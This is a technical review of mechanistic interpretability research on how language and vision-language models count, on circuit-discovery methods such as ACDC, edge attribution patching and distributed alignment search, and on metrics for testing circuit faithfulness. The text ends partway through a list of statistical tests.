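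The logit lens gave consistent results. At the last prompt token, the right number first entered the ten most likely tokens between layers 19 and 26 and ranked first by layers 27 and 28. Che and colleagues report similar patterns in other vision-language models. *Getting to the Point* also reports a similar transition, which was generally sharper in models that learned to point at each object before giving a total. In those models, the layer where it occurred also varied less with the count.

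Che and colleagues also patched single attention heads, and 43 of 784 changed the logit difference by more than 0.05. Some of these heads, mostly in layers 18 to 24, attend to the image and write vectors that decode to number words. Others, in later layers, attend little to the image but also write such vectors, and the researchers conclude that these heads gather information that earlier heads have moved. The patching results support the claim that the heads matter, but the evidence for their separate roles is weaker because it comes from attention patterns and decoding.

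They criticise earlier work, including CountScope, for relying on probes with simple synthetic images. They point out that a linear probe can reach 99% accuracy on such images before the language model has processed anything, so its success is weak evidence of what the model does. This is a good argument against linear probes here, but it applies less to CountScope, which needs the model itself to produce the number.

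### Counts beyond the trained range

Vision-language models often miscount more than a few objects, and the cause could be in seeing the objects, combining them into a quantity or naming that quantity. In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) built a small model with two encoder layers and two language layers to separate these possible causes. They trained it to count characters in text up to 99, but black stones in images of Go boards only up to 49. White stones served as distractors, so the model could not rely on how full the board was.

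The model counted text perfectly up to 99 but stones only up to 49, and its accuracy on stones fell to 0% at 50. Its wrong answers were often the same few numbers, such as 49, 5 or 6.

Pang and colleagues then trained a linear probe on the encoder's output to detect whether each patch held a black stone, using only boards with up to 49. They added up its yes answers to get what they call the hidden number:

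$$N_H = \sum_{i=1}^{361} f(z_i)$$

where $z_i$ is the vector for one of the board's 361 positions and $f$ is 1 if the probe detects a black stone there. This sum matched the true count up to 120 stones, so the encoder still distinguished the stones on boards far fuller than those in training. For a causal check, they masked the vectors of one to five detected stones on boards within the trained range. The model's answer fell by exactly the number of stones masked.

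In another task, the model had to say whether an image and a text contained the same number of items. It was right more than 70% of the time for 50 to 99 stones, compared with 50% for guessing, although accuracy declined towards the top of that range. Pang and colleagues conclude that the model has some representation of the quantity but never learned to map visual quantities above 49 to number words. They also report that counting stones and counting characters mostly depended on different attention heads.

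The evidence that the model represents the stones is stronger than the evidence for this conclusion. The probe finds stones one at a time and the researchers add them up, so a model could represent every stone and still fail to form an accurate total. The comparison task requires some overall quantity, but a rough one may be enough for 70% accuracy. The masking check stops at 49, so it doesn't show what the model does with stones beyond the range where it fails.

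Qwen3-VL-32B behaved similarly on smaller boards with up to 20 stones. Its accuracy fell after about five stones and was close to zero by 15, while the count read from its hidden states was off by less than 0.1 on average. Probes were more than 99% accurate at each of the first 40 language layers and slightly less accurate near the end.

### Wrong answers when the count is readable

Several studies of text reach a related conclusion. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, gave seven models identical lists of 3 to 15 items. When a model answered wrongly, a linear probe on its last layer still recovered the true count 85% to 96% of the time. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports that the count was readable at every depth tested in six larger models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, but that the answer position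 did not use the direction the probe had found.

The wrong answers varied between models. Two Qwen2.5 models and Gemma 2 27B often replaced an odd count with a nearby even one, while Llama 3.1 70B usually counted too low. Although Gemma and the Qwen models made the same kind of mistake, reversing and halving the output of a late MLP block corrected 20% and 25% of the odd-length errors in the two Qwen models but only 5.5% in Gemma. In the larger Qwen model, this change corrected 84 answers but made 182 correct answers wrong.

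Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, attributes miscounting to a late MLP block that overwrites the correct count. In three small models that could not count ten repeated words, a block 85% to 93% of the way through the network wrote the wrong number. The logit lens results support this account best for Llama-3.2-3B, where the leading number changed from 10 to 14 at that block. In the other two models, the leading number was already wrong before the block, which changed it from 12 to 8 in Llama-3.2-1B and from 7 to 8 in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

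The probes in that study, when applied at the last token, could also recover the count from the prompt's length, because each extra word makes the prompt one token longer. This may help explain why Venkatesh's probes worked from the first layer in Llama-3.2-1B, whereas with CountScope the numbers 1 to 9 became decodable one after another between about layers 5 and 16. Hasani and colleagues interpret this gradual pattern as evidence that larger counts need more layers. The early probe results do not refute this, because a probe may be able to read the prompt's length long before the model has a number it can use.

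Another proposal is that the model encodes the count in a form that its output step cannot use. Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, found that the directions encoding the count in Qwen3-8B are almost at right angles to the output weights for the digits. Retraining only those nine rows of weights raised accuracy from 13.7% to 60.7% when the model had to choose among digits, but left it at 0% when the model could write freely. Small changes to the attention weights gave 83.1% accuracy in free writing, so the output step can't be the whole problem. The angles are also weaker evidence than they seem, because Garcia's probes used the tokens that name the items, whereas the model computes its answer from the last token. Sunnam, Magazine and colleagues, in *The Unembedding Bottleneck*, also attribute failures on single-digit counts to the output step.

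### Long lists and written steps

For longer lists, a model can write down several smaller counts instead of keeping track of one large count. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy*, Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) divided lists with vertical bars and asked models to report a count for each part before adding the counts together.

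| Model | List length | Accuracy, plain list | Plain list with steps | Divided list | Divided list with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11–20 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41–50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 91–100 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91–100 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.91 |

Qwen and GPT-4o improved little with only the bars or only the steps. The counter restarts at each bar, and a model that must answer at once often seems to give the count for the largest part instead of the sum. Such answers account for 43.6% of Llama 3 8B's errors on divided lists of 11 to 30 items without steps, but only 13% of Qwen's. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved with either change, so not every model needs both.

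In Qwen2.5-7B, CountScope found each part's count mainly at that part's last item and last comma. When the model wrote the count for a part, attention to these tokens was strongest in layers 19 to 23. Blocking single heads showed that one head in layer 22 mattered most for writing the partial counts and another in the same layer for the total. CountScope also swapped one partial count's activations between two answers, one with partial counts of 7, 4 and 8 and the other with 5, 6 and 3. Swapping the activations for the 4 and the 6 moved the totals from 19 and 14 towards 21 and 12, as expected if the model adds the values stored there.

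Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, studied a harder case, counting records scattered through a long passage. Across 12 groups of models, letting the models reason before answering raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points. Without this reasoning, median accuracy in short passages fell from 100% for three records to 0% for twenty.

When Qwen3-8B answered directly, some attention heads attended to all the records at once from the answer position. Disabling 32 of these heads changed the count by 54.5% on average, compared with 4.0% for random heads in the same layers. When the model reasoned first, heads attended to one record at a time as it listed them, and the final answer depended on the written list. Zeroing the activations of the original records left accuracy at 97%, while zeroing those of the reasoning reduced it to 1%. *Counting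 on Thinking* (2026) describes a similar process for counting letters, in which the model writes intermediate counts and the final answer position attends to them.

Shan and colleagues also looked for a counter in reasoning that had no item numbers. They copied the activations of a later item over those of the item before it. In 24 of 30 trials, Qwen3-8B skipped ahead to the record that followed the copied item, compared with none in a control. The copying may have moved a counter forward by one. But the copied activations also contain the record itself, as the researchers acknowledge, so the model might instead find whichever record comes after it in the passage.

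Shan and colleagues' results conflict with CountScope on whether steering can change a model's count. CountScope added the average difference between, for example, third and sixth items to a third item, and the answer moved as predicted, with scores from 0.60 to 0.85. Shan and colleagues tried to steer the count at the last record with directions from a regression, but this did not reliably move the answer either way in any layer. CountScope changed layers 21 to 26 together, used neat lists of repeated words and computed its directions differently. Shan and colleagues used other models, long passages and only ten prompts per model. Any of these differences could explain the conflict.

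They also conflict with the studies in which the count stays accurate until late in the network. In Qwen3-8B without reasoning, a regression recovered each record's position with an $R^2$ of 0.91, but a classifier predicted the exact position correctly only 46% of the time. These figures are compatible because, for positions spread evenly from 1 to 10, an $R^2$ of 0.91 still leaves a typical error of about 0.86, which is enough to confuse neighbouring numbers often. The model's count may therefore be imprecise from the start when records are scattered, whereas for short lists the count is accurate but the model fails to report it.

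### Text and images compared

| Step | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Register the items | Items and commas carry a running number. | Patches show where objects are, and background patches also carry the count. |
| Form a total | The count builds up from left to right. | The vision encoder can combine all patches before the language model starts. |
| Store the total | Mostly at the final item and comma. | Often near the last object, but also elsewhere. |
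| Move it to the answer position | Mainly layers 19–23 in Qwen2.5-7B. | Mainly layers 15–22 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. |

The most consistent finding is that information about the count moves to the answer position late in the network, and something similar happens at the CLS token of the counting vision transformer. The architecture requires such a move at some point, but it could have happened in the first few layers, and in all the models studied here it happened later. The close agreement between the two Qwen models is weaker evidence that the results generalise, because both belong to the same family and have 28 layers.

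When Hasani and colleagues replaced every comma's activation with that of the first comma, the probability of the right number fell by 0.75 for repeated words and 0.97 for mixed lists. Qwen2.5 still counted repeated words correctly 97% of the time with no separators, so it can count without commas, even though it relies on them when they are present. Llama 3 was correct only 19% of the time without separators. Most images have no exact equivalent of separators, but lines that divide an image into four regions seem to work somewhat like the bars in a list. Adding these lines raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on 10 to 20 objects from 10.0% to 50.4%, even without written steps.

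Most of these image experiments use objects that each fit one patch or token, which real objects rarely do. *ResVision* (2026) reports that when three objects share two tokens, the object on the boundary between them is 57% harder to distinguish from its neighbours by its features. When a model had to count 18 objects packed into 12 tokens, its attention moved along the row until step 15 and then stayed in one place. A linear classifier could still recover the count from the encoder's tokens, so here too the model failed even though the information was present.

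Simple images aren't always easier for these models. LLaVA-1.5-7B counted black dots correctly 24% of the time and objects in generated, photo-like images 54% of the time. Che and colleagues trained models on 8,000 images of dots and polygons and also changed the models' attention. This improved results on real photographs, from 58.8% to 64.2% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Some of what the models learned therefore carries over to photographs, but this doesn't show that they count dots and photographed objects in the same way.

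Photographs also let a model answer without counting, because many objects have a usual number of parts. *CounterCount* (2026) tested models on images altered to make that number wrong, and the models often gave it anyway. Replacing a word such as "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the models' expectation of the usual number seems to come from recognising the object in the image. Black dots and Go stones have no usual number, so experiments with them cannot detect this kind of error.

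## How to search for circuits and subspaces

Che and colleagues looked for the attention heads involved in counting dots by patching all 784 heads of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one at a time. Testing the connections between those heads would have taken far longer, because the model has 296,352 pairs of heads in different layers and each needs a separate run for every pair of images. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small, a much smaller model. That count includes connections involving MLP blocks, the input and the output, and it treats each head's query, key and value inputs separately. Testing all of these connections on 100 pairs of prompts would take more than 3 million runs.

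Those runs would also measure each connection alone. A circuit leaves out thousands of connections at once, and single patches may not predict the joint effect. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, therefore state the aim as a search over sets:

$$\min_{C}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\tilde x)}\big[D\big(p_G(y \mid x)\,\|\,p_C(y \mid x,\tilde x)\big)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad 1-\frac{|C|}{|G|}\ge c$$

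$G$ is the set of all connections and $C$ is the circuit. The circuit's output $p_C$ is the network's output on the clean input $x$ when every connection outside $C$ is given its value from the corrupted input $\tilde x$. $D$ is usually the KL divergence. The circuit must leave out at least a share $c$ of the connections, such as 99%. GPT-2 small has $2^{32491}$ possible sets of connections, so no practical method tries them all.

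### Greedy pruning

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, removes connections one at a time and never puts them back:

1. Run the network on the corrupted inputs and save the activations.
2. Start at the output and work backwards through the components.
3. For each connection into the current component, substitute the corrupted value and measure the KL divergence from the full network's output.
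4. If the divergence rises by less than a threshold $\tau$, leave the connection out for good. Otherwise, restore it.

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's about 32,000 connections. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

The threshold limits how much each removal can raise the divergence, but not the total increase. With $\tau = 0.01$, a hundred removals that each raise the divergence by 0.009 would all pass, and together they would raise it by 0.9. The order of testing can also affect which connections remain. If two connections carry the same information, ACDC removes whichever it tests first and then has to keep the other. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) argues that such choices help explain why ACDC can return circuits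 that look different but do the same computation.

The choice of replacement values also affects which circuit a search finds. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two small transformers whose weights come from human-written programs, so the correct circuits are known. ACDC recovered these circuits poorly when it replaced activations with those from corrupted inputs, but it recovered them perfectly at any threshold above 0 when it used zeros instead.

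ACDC also remains slow, because it still needs a run for each connection it tests.

### Estimating every patch at once

Attribution patching replaces all these runs with an estimate. It multiplies the change in an activation by the gradient of the metric, which is the rate at which the metric changes as the activation changes:

$$\text{score} = (a_{\text{corrupted}} - a_{\text{clean}})^\top \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{a_{\text{clean}}}$$

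Here $m$ is a metric such as the logit difference. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, apply the formula to connections, a method they call edge attribution patching (EAP). For a connection from A to B, the change is in A's output and the gradient is at B's input. B's input is a sum, so every connection into it has the same gradient. Scoring all 32,491 connections therefore takes only one clean run, one corrupted run and one backward pass to compute the gradients. The researcher ranks the connections by absolute score and keeps the top *k*.

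The estimate assumes that the metric changes linearly, and it can be completely wrong when the metric doesn't. Suppose the metric is min(*a*, 1), and *a* is 2 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching changes the metric from 1 to 0, an effect of −1. But the metric is flat at *a* = 2, so the gradient and the score are both 0.

Averaging the gradient along the path from 2 to 0 fixes this. The gradient is 0 for the first half of the path and 1 for the second half, so the average is 0.5 and the score is 0.5 × (−2) = −1, which is correct. Hanna and colleagues use this idea in EAP-IG (IG stands for integrated gradients), but they average over only five points. In the example, these would be 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, which give an average gradient of 0.4 and a score of −0.8.

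For a whole network, EAP-IG blends the clean and corrupted input vectors and runs the network on each blend. The activations inside the network may not follow straight paths between their clean and corrupted values, so the averaged score may not match the effect of a patch as it does in the example. A variant that interpolates the activations themselves takes more compute because the number of runs also grows with the number of layers, as Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) explain in *MIB*, a benchmark for these methods.

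EAP-IG also makes it possible to use KL divergence as the metric. Plain EAP takes the gradient on the clean input, where the network's divergence from itself is 0. This is the lowest possible value, so the gradient is also 0 and every connection gets a score of 0. EAP-IG uses gradients on blended inputs, where they are usually not 0.

Less extreme curves also distort the scores. On a task of completing Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that EAP scores explained only 27% of the variation in real patching effects and tended to be about twice as large as those effects. Yet EAP recovered known circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks, so a ranking can evidently be useful even when the individual estimates are poor.

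Relevance patching (*RelP*; Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the change in activation but replaces the gradient with a coefficient computed by treating many of the network's nonlinear steps as multiplication by a fixed number. For example, GPT-2's activation function multiplies its input by a factor that depends on that input, and RelP holds this factor at its clean value. It also fixes the attention weights and the scaling that normalises each vector.

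In the example, min(*a*, 1) at *a* = 2 equals 0.5 × *a*. Holding the 0.5 fixed gives 0.5 × (−2) = −1, again the right answer, without averaging over a path. But the trick would fail if the corrupted value were 1 instead of 0. Patching would then change nothing, and EAP and path averaging would both correctly give 0, but the fixed factor would give −0.5.

The change can help greatly on real networks. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared scores with the results of actual patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The gains were smaller for attention outputs. Fixing the attention weights is a drawback here because the score then ignores any effect that a component has by changing where later heads attend, which is how some heads in the IOI circuit work.

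### Learning which connections to keep

A learned mask gives each connection a number $z$ between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the clean value gets through. The input to component *i* becomes

$$\sum_{j} \big[z_{ji}\,a_j + (1-z_{ji})\,\tilde a_j\big]$$

where $a_j$ is the output of an earlier component in the current run and $\tilde a_j$ is its output on the corrupted input. The network's weights stay fixed. Gradient descent adjusts only the masks, to keep the output close to the full network's while a penalty pushes most of the masks to 0. At the end, the researcher rounds each mask to 0 or 1, for example with a cut-off of 0.5.

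Bhaskar and colleagues' Edge Pruning learns a mask for each connection, whereas the earlier method that Conmy and colleagues had adapted learns masks for whole components. With only the connection masks, training had trouble removing enough connections, so Bhaskar and colleagues added a second set of masks that can switch off a component's entire output. The method needs a lot of memory because each component receives its own mixture of all the earlier components' outputs. They still ran it on CodeLlama-13B and found circuits that matched the model's performance on logic problems with about 0.04% of its 3.88 million connections.

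Because training adjusts all the masks together, it can detect when two connections matter only in combination. It can also overfit the training examples, so Bhaskar and colleagues chose their IOI circuit with 200 training and 200 validation sentences and tested it on 36,084 others. A circuit that works with a mask at 0.6 may also behave differently when that mask is rounded to 1.

| Method | Computation for one pair of inputs | Main weakness |
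|---|---|---|
| Patching each connection | 32,491 runs in GPT-2 small | Ignores combined effects |
| ACDC | About one run per connection tested | Depends on the order and threshold |
| EAP | Two forward passes, one backward | Fails where the metric is flat or curved |
| EAP-IG | About five times the gradient work of EAP | Relies on blended inputs that never occur normally |
| RelP | Two forward passes, one backward | Ignores changes in the factors it fixes |
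| Learned masks | Repeated training steps and much more memory | Can overfit, and rounding changes the circuit |

Researchers can also combine methods. Syed and colleagues suggest discarding most connections with EAP and then running ACDC on the rest. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) also starts with EAP but then uses learned masks. The initial pruning has to be cautious, because connections that matter only jointly may have low individual scores. Most of these methods also need a corrupted version of every input. When there is no natural one, the mask method IBCircuit can work from clean inputs alone. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) include IBCircuit in their *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*.

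### Searching inside a vector

Circuit search usually treats a component's output as a whole, but one vector can carry several quantities. Suppose a network counts shapes by computing $A - 2R$, where $A$ is the black area and $R$ is the number of rectangles. It stores $A$ and $R$ in two neurons as $h_1 = A + R$ and $h_2 = A - R$, and later layers compute the count as $-0.5h_1 + 1.5h_2$.

| Image | *A* | *R* | $(h_1, h_2)$ | Count |
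|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: 2 squares, 1 rectangle | 5 | 1 | (6, 4) | 3 |
| Source: 1 square, 2 rectangles | 7 | 2 | (9, 5) | 3 |

If the network works this way, giving the base image the source's area should produce 7 − 2 = 5. Copying the first neuron gives 1.5 and copying the second gives 4.5, because each neuron mixes the two quantities. The researcher has to copy a direction instead:

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + (v^\top h_{\text{source}} - v^\top h_{\text{base}})\,v$$

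With $v = (1,1)/\sqrt2$, the patched vector is (8, 6) and the output is 5. This would be good evidence for the hypothesis, since neither image has five shapes.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such directions by training. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) start with an algorithm that the network might implement. They choose one of its variables, a layer, and the number of dimensions to give the variable. For many pairs of inputs, they use the algorithm to compute the answer to the first input when the variable takes its value from the second. Gradient descent then learns a rotation of the layer's activation space so that copying the chosen dimensions from the second input's activations into the first's produces these answers as often as possible. The network itself stays fixed. The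 search is scored by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the predicted answer. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) adds a learned mask that sets the number of dimensions.

Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to answer "true" if two pairs of objects either both match or both differ. The natural algorithm first compares the objects in each pair. DAS found subspaces for these two comparisons with an accuracy of 1.00, while a direct search over groups of whole neurons reached at most 0.60. These scores come from the examples used to train the rotation.

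Even a perfect score may not show what a subspace contains. In a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, DAS found a subspace that appeared to represent whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". A second search split this subspace almost perfectly into two parts, one identifying each word. The subspace seems to have stored the words themselves, and later layers could compute the relation from them. Likewise, a subspace that passes the test for black area might hold the position of every black patch.

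### The subspace illusion

A subspace patch can also work by a route that the network does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) demonstrate this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a network that copies its input *x* to its output:

$$h = (x,\,0,\,x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x$$

Only $h_3$ carries the input through to the output. The first unit is disconnected, meaning it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always 0. Patching along the direction that combines these two units, $v = (1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the hidden vector to (3, 2, 1) and the output to 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the output for an input of 5, even though the patch leaves $h_3$ unchanged. The disconnected unit's value differs between the two inputs, and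 the patch uses that difference to activate the dormant unit.

This can easily happen in MLP blocks. A block in GPT-2 small compresses 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the larger vector don't affect its output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a direction that encodes which name comes first in an IOI sentence. They swapped that order and measured how much of the logit difference disappeared. A value above 100% means the model came to prefer the wrong name on average.

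| What they patched in layer 8 | Logit difference removed (%) | Answers changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8 | 0.0 |
| Learned direction in the MLP activation | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5 | 63.1 |

Their main test for the illusion is to remove the disconnected part. This eliminates most of the effect in the MLP block but hardly changes it in the residual stream, where earlier work had also located this signal.

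They also show that patching one direction in an MLP block is roughly equivalent to a ROME edit. An edit might therefore succeed by activating a dormant direction, even in a block that does not store the fact. This could explain why Hase and colleagues found that tracing barely predicted where edits would work.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that these patches reveal facts about how a network represents information across many units, and that a good direction may well have a disconnected part because real activations normally vary along disconnected directions too.

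To show that the test can reject a correct answer, they apply it to $h_3$ in the copying network. Without its disconnected part, this direction becomes (0, 0.4, 0.2), and the same patch gives 1.8 instead of 5. But the patching formula requires a vector of length 1. Rescaling the shortened vector to that length makes the output 5, so $h_3$ passes. The illusory direction then passes too, because the network has only one output and the remaining part always points the same way. So this small network can't show whether the test is reliable.

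Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. They regard a direction that changes only 4.2% of answers as a failed search rather than a misleading success. A patch can also halve the logit difference without changing the answer, for example by lowering the right answer's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued that partial effects still matter, since several components may each contribute part of a signal. Wu and colleagues also object that each direction in the experiments on facts was trained on a single pair of facts. Such a direction may only insert one particular answer, so they recommend training on many examples and testing on others.

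The two groups agree on more than their argument suggests. When Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI search, the directions they found changed 70% of answers in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP block. Whatever the MLP result is called, the 46.7% figure does not establish that this block normally carries the order of the names, because patching the whole block does not have that effect.

### How flexible the map may be

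A rotation is only one way to divide a vector into variables. Geiger and colleagues' definition allows any invertible function. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS in these broader terms, with a learned "alignment function" between activations and variables.

A more flexible map makes it easier to fit the wrong algorithm. In the two-neuron example, another hypothesis is that the network counts squares and rectangles separately and adds them. Copying the number of squares from the source should then give 1 + 1 = 2. No single direction reproduces this algorithm's answers exactly for every pair of images. But a linear map that can stretch and skew the space, not just rotate it, can use the number of squares ($-h_1 + 2h_2$) and the number of rectangles as its coordinates. Swapping the first coordinate gives (5, 3), and the output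 is exactly 2. With this map, both algorithms fit the same network perfectly.

Sutter and colleagues (2025) extend this argument to unrestricted alignment maps, which can fit almost any algorithm to a network. Suppose that every image produces a different activation and that the network can give every answer from 1 to 10. For any variable, such as the number of shapes in the left half of the image, a sufficiently flexible map can put the variable's value in one coordinate and a code for the whole image in the others. After a swap, the map back to activations can work like a lookup table and send each new combination to an activation that produces the predicted answer. Every swap then succeeds because the map does the computation.

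Restricting the map to rotations reduces this risk but does not remove it. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks that performed at chance on the pair-comparison task. In small networks, DAS could not raise interchange accuracy. In networks whose hidden layers were orders of magnitude larger than their 16-number input, accuracy rose because the search had far more random structure to exploit.

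Probes raise the same problem, since a powerful probe can compute a variable that the network did not. Researchers should therefore decide how flexible the map may be before they search, then repeat the search with an untrained network and with rival algorithms. A rotation is a sensible default, but it assumes that the network stores its variables in orthogonal subspaces, which needs separate evidence.

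### Heads, neurons or features

The choice of unit also affects how much compute a search takes. Using attention heads and MLP blocks requires no extra training, and there are few enough of them to test directly. But Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that a list of connections between them usually doesn't show which token positions matter, or which features inside a component matter. Searching for whole components instead of connections takes even less compute, but it gives a cruder circuit, because keeping a component means keeping everything it sends to later ones.

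Searching over neurons gives more detail, and gradient-based scores have made it practical. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports a search in Llama 3.1 8B on sentences where the verb must agree with the subject ("The parents are"). Most of the reduction in circuit size, a factor of about 100, came from using the expanded activations inside MLP blocks. Replacing integrated gradients with RelP, which needs one backward pass instead of ten, closed the remaining gap to sparse-autoencoder features. About 200 neurons were then enough to reproduce the behaviour almost completely, counting the same neuron at two token positions as two. Such a circuit does not show which attention heads carry information between tokens.

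Sparse-autoencoder features are often easier to name, but they usually require a separate autoencoder for each layer, and each autoencoder reproduces the activations only approximately. Researchers can include the remaining error in a circuit as an error term, but they cannot interpret it. One concept may also split into several features, or a specific feature may absorb cases that a general one should cover. In MIB, these features were no better than ordinary neurons for locating variables.

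Transcoders have similar drawbacks. They are trained to imitate an MLP block using a few active features at a time, so researchers can trace a circuit's computation through the block. But that circuit describes the imitation, and researchers still have to test it in the original network.

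## How to test whether a circuit is faithful

A search returns a circuit whether or not the network computes its answers that way. The basic test is to ablate everything outside the circuit and check how much of the behaviour survives. In MIB, Mueller and colleagues define faithfulness as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(N) - m(\emptyset)}$$

where $m$ is the average logit difference for the full network $N$, for the circuit $C$, and for the empty circuit $\emptyset$, in which every component is ablated. If the full network scores 4.0, the empty circuit 0.5 and the candidate 3.3, the candidate's faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8.

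Some researchers leave out the empty circuit and report $m(C)/m(N)$, which would be 0.825 here. On that scale, the empty circuit would score 0.125 even though it recovers nothing. Others report a difference between the two outputs or their KL divergence, for which 0 is best. Readers therefore need the formula to interpret a faithfulness score.

Completeness tests the reverse. The researcher ablates the circuit, leaves the rest of the network running, and measures how much of the behaviour remains:

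$$\text{share remaining} = \frac{m(N \setminus C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(N) - m(\emptyset)}$$

If the network still scores 2.25 without the circuit, half of the behaviour remains (1.75 / 3.5). Removing a complete circuit would leave none of the behaviour.

Minimality means that the circuit contains nothing it could do without. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, measure how much a connection $e$ contributes by removing it from the circuit:

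$$\delta(e, C) = \mathbb{E}\,\big|s(C(x), y) - s(C_{-e}(x), y)\big|$$

Here $s$ scores the output on input $x$ against the right answer $y$. A connection is unnecessary if this change is negligible.

A circuit can pass some of these tests and fail others. The whole network is faithful and complete, but far from minimal. If either of two heads can produce the answer alone, a circuit with only one of them is faithful and minimal but incomplete, because the other head still produces the answer when the circuit is removed.

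### Scores above 1

Faithfulness can exceed 1, because components outside a circuit may reduce the model's preference for the right answer. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a score of 3.48 for a circuit in Pythia-70M that handles one kind of temporarily ambiguous sentence. Adding features to the circuit moved its score slowly, and not always steadily, towards 1. The small circuit favoured the right continuation much more strongly than the full model did, so it was a poor description of the model.

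Averaging can hide such errors. Suppose a circuit recovers 40% of the effect on one prompt, scoring 0.4, and overshoots on another, scoring 1.6. The average is a perfect 1.0, although the circuit is off by 0.6 on both prompts. Reporting the individual scores, or averaging their distances from 1, would reveal this.

The average is less misleading in *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026), where circuits of 20 neurons had an average faithfulness of 1.01 over 16 prompts, with individual scores from 0.91 to 1.11.

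### Faithful but incomplete

Korznikov and colleagues' network is a small language model trained on children's stories. In each layer, only 8 of the 8,192 MLP neurons can be active at any token, which makes individual neurons easier to interpret. For each prompt, Korznikov and colleagues added neurons to a circuit and tracked two ratios:

$$F = \frac{P_{\text{circuit}}}{P_{\text{full}}}, \qquad C = \frac{P_{\text{ablated}}}{P_{\text{full}}}$$

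Two scores, $F$ and $C$, compare the probability of the predicted word in an altered model with its probability in the full model. $F$ is measured when only the circuit runs and should ideally be 1. $C$ is measured when only the circuit is ablated and should ideally be 0. For example, the full model predicts "eat" with a probability of 98% after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". A circuit of 11 neurons reached $F$ = 0.96 and $C$ = 0.20 on this sentence, while ablating 11 random neurons left the probability almost unchanged.

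They report that faithfulness levels off before completeness. The clearest case is a prompt that ends in "mirror". Three neurons were enough to reach $F$ = 0.96, but ablating them left 90.5% of the original probability. With 20 neurons, $F$ was 1.00, and ablation still left 62.5%. The model evidently has other ways to produce the same word. A researcher who measured only faithfulness would have stopped at three neurons and missed them.

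This order does not always hold, even in their own results. For a prompt that ends in "cry", ablating three neurons was enough to remove at least 80% of the probability, but reproducing the prediction took 15. With cut-offs of 0.95 for $F$ and 0.2 for $C$, completeness met its cut-off first for nine of the 16 prompts and faithfulness did for six, so neither measure can replace the other.

### Random circuits and statistical tests

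A faithfulness of 0.8 is unimpressive if most circuits of the same size reach it, so researchers compare a candidate with random circuits. The sizes have to match because a larger circuit usually preserves more of the behaviour. Shi and colleagues formally test whether the candidate is more faithful than a chosen share of the random circuits, such as 90%.

How much a comparison with random circuits proves depends on how the researcher draws them. Connections picked at random from the whole network may do almost nothing together, in which case nearly any sensible candidate will outperform them. Circuits that keep most of the candidate and replace only part of it are harder to outperform.

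Shi and colleagues also propose three stricter tests, which compare a circuit with an ideal one:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each outperform the other on about half of the inputs.
- Independence: once the circuit is ablated, the remaining network's score on an input should be statistically independent of the full model's score.
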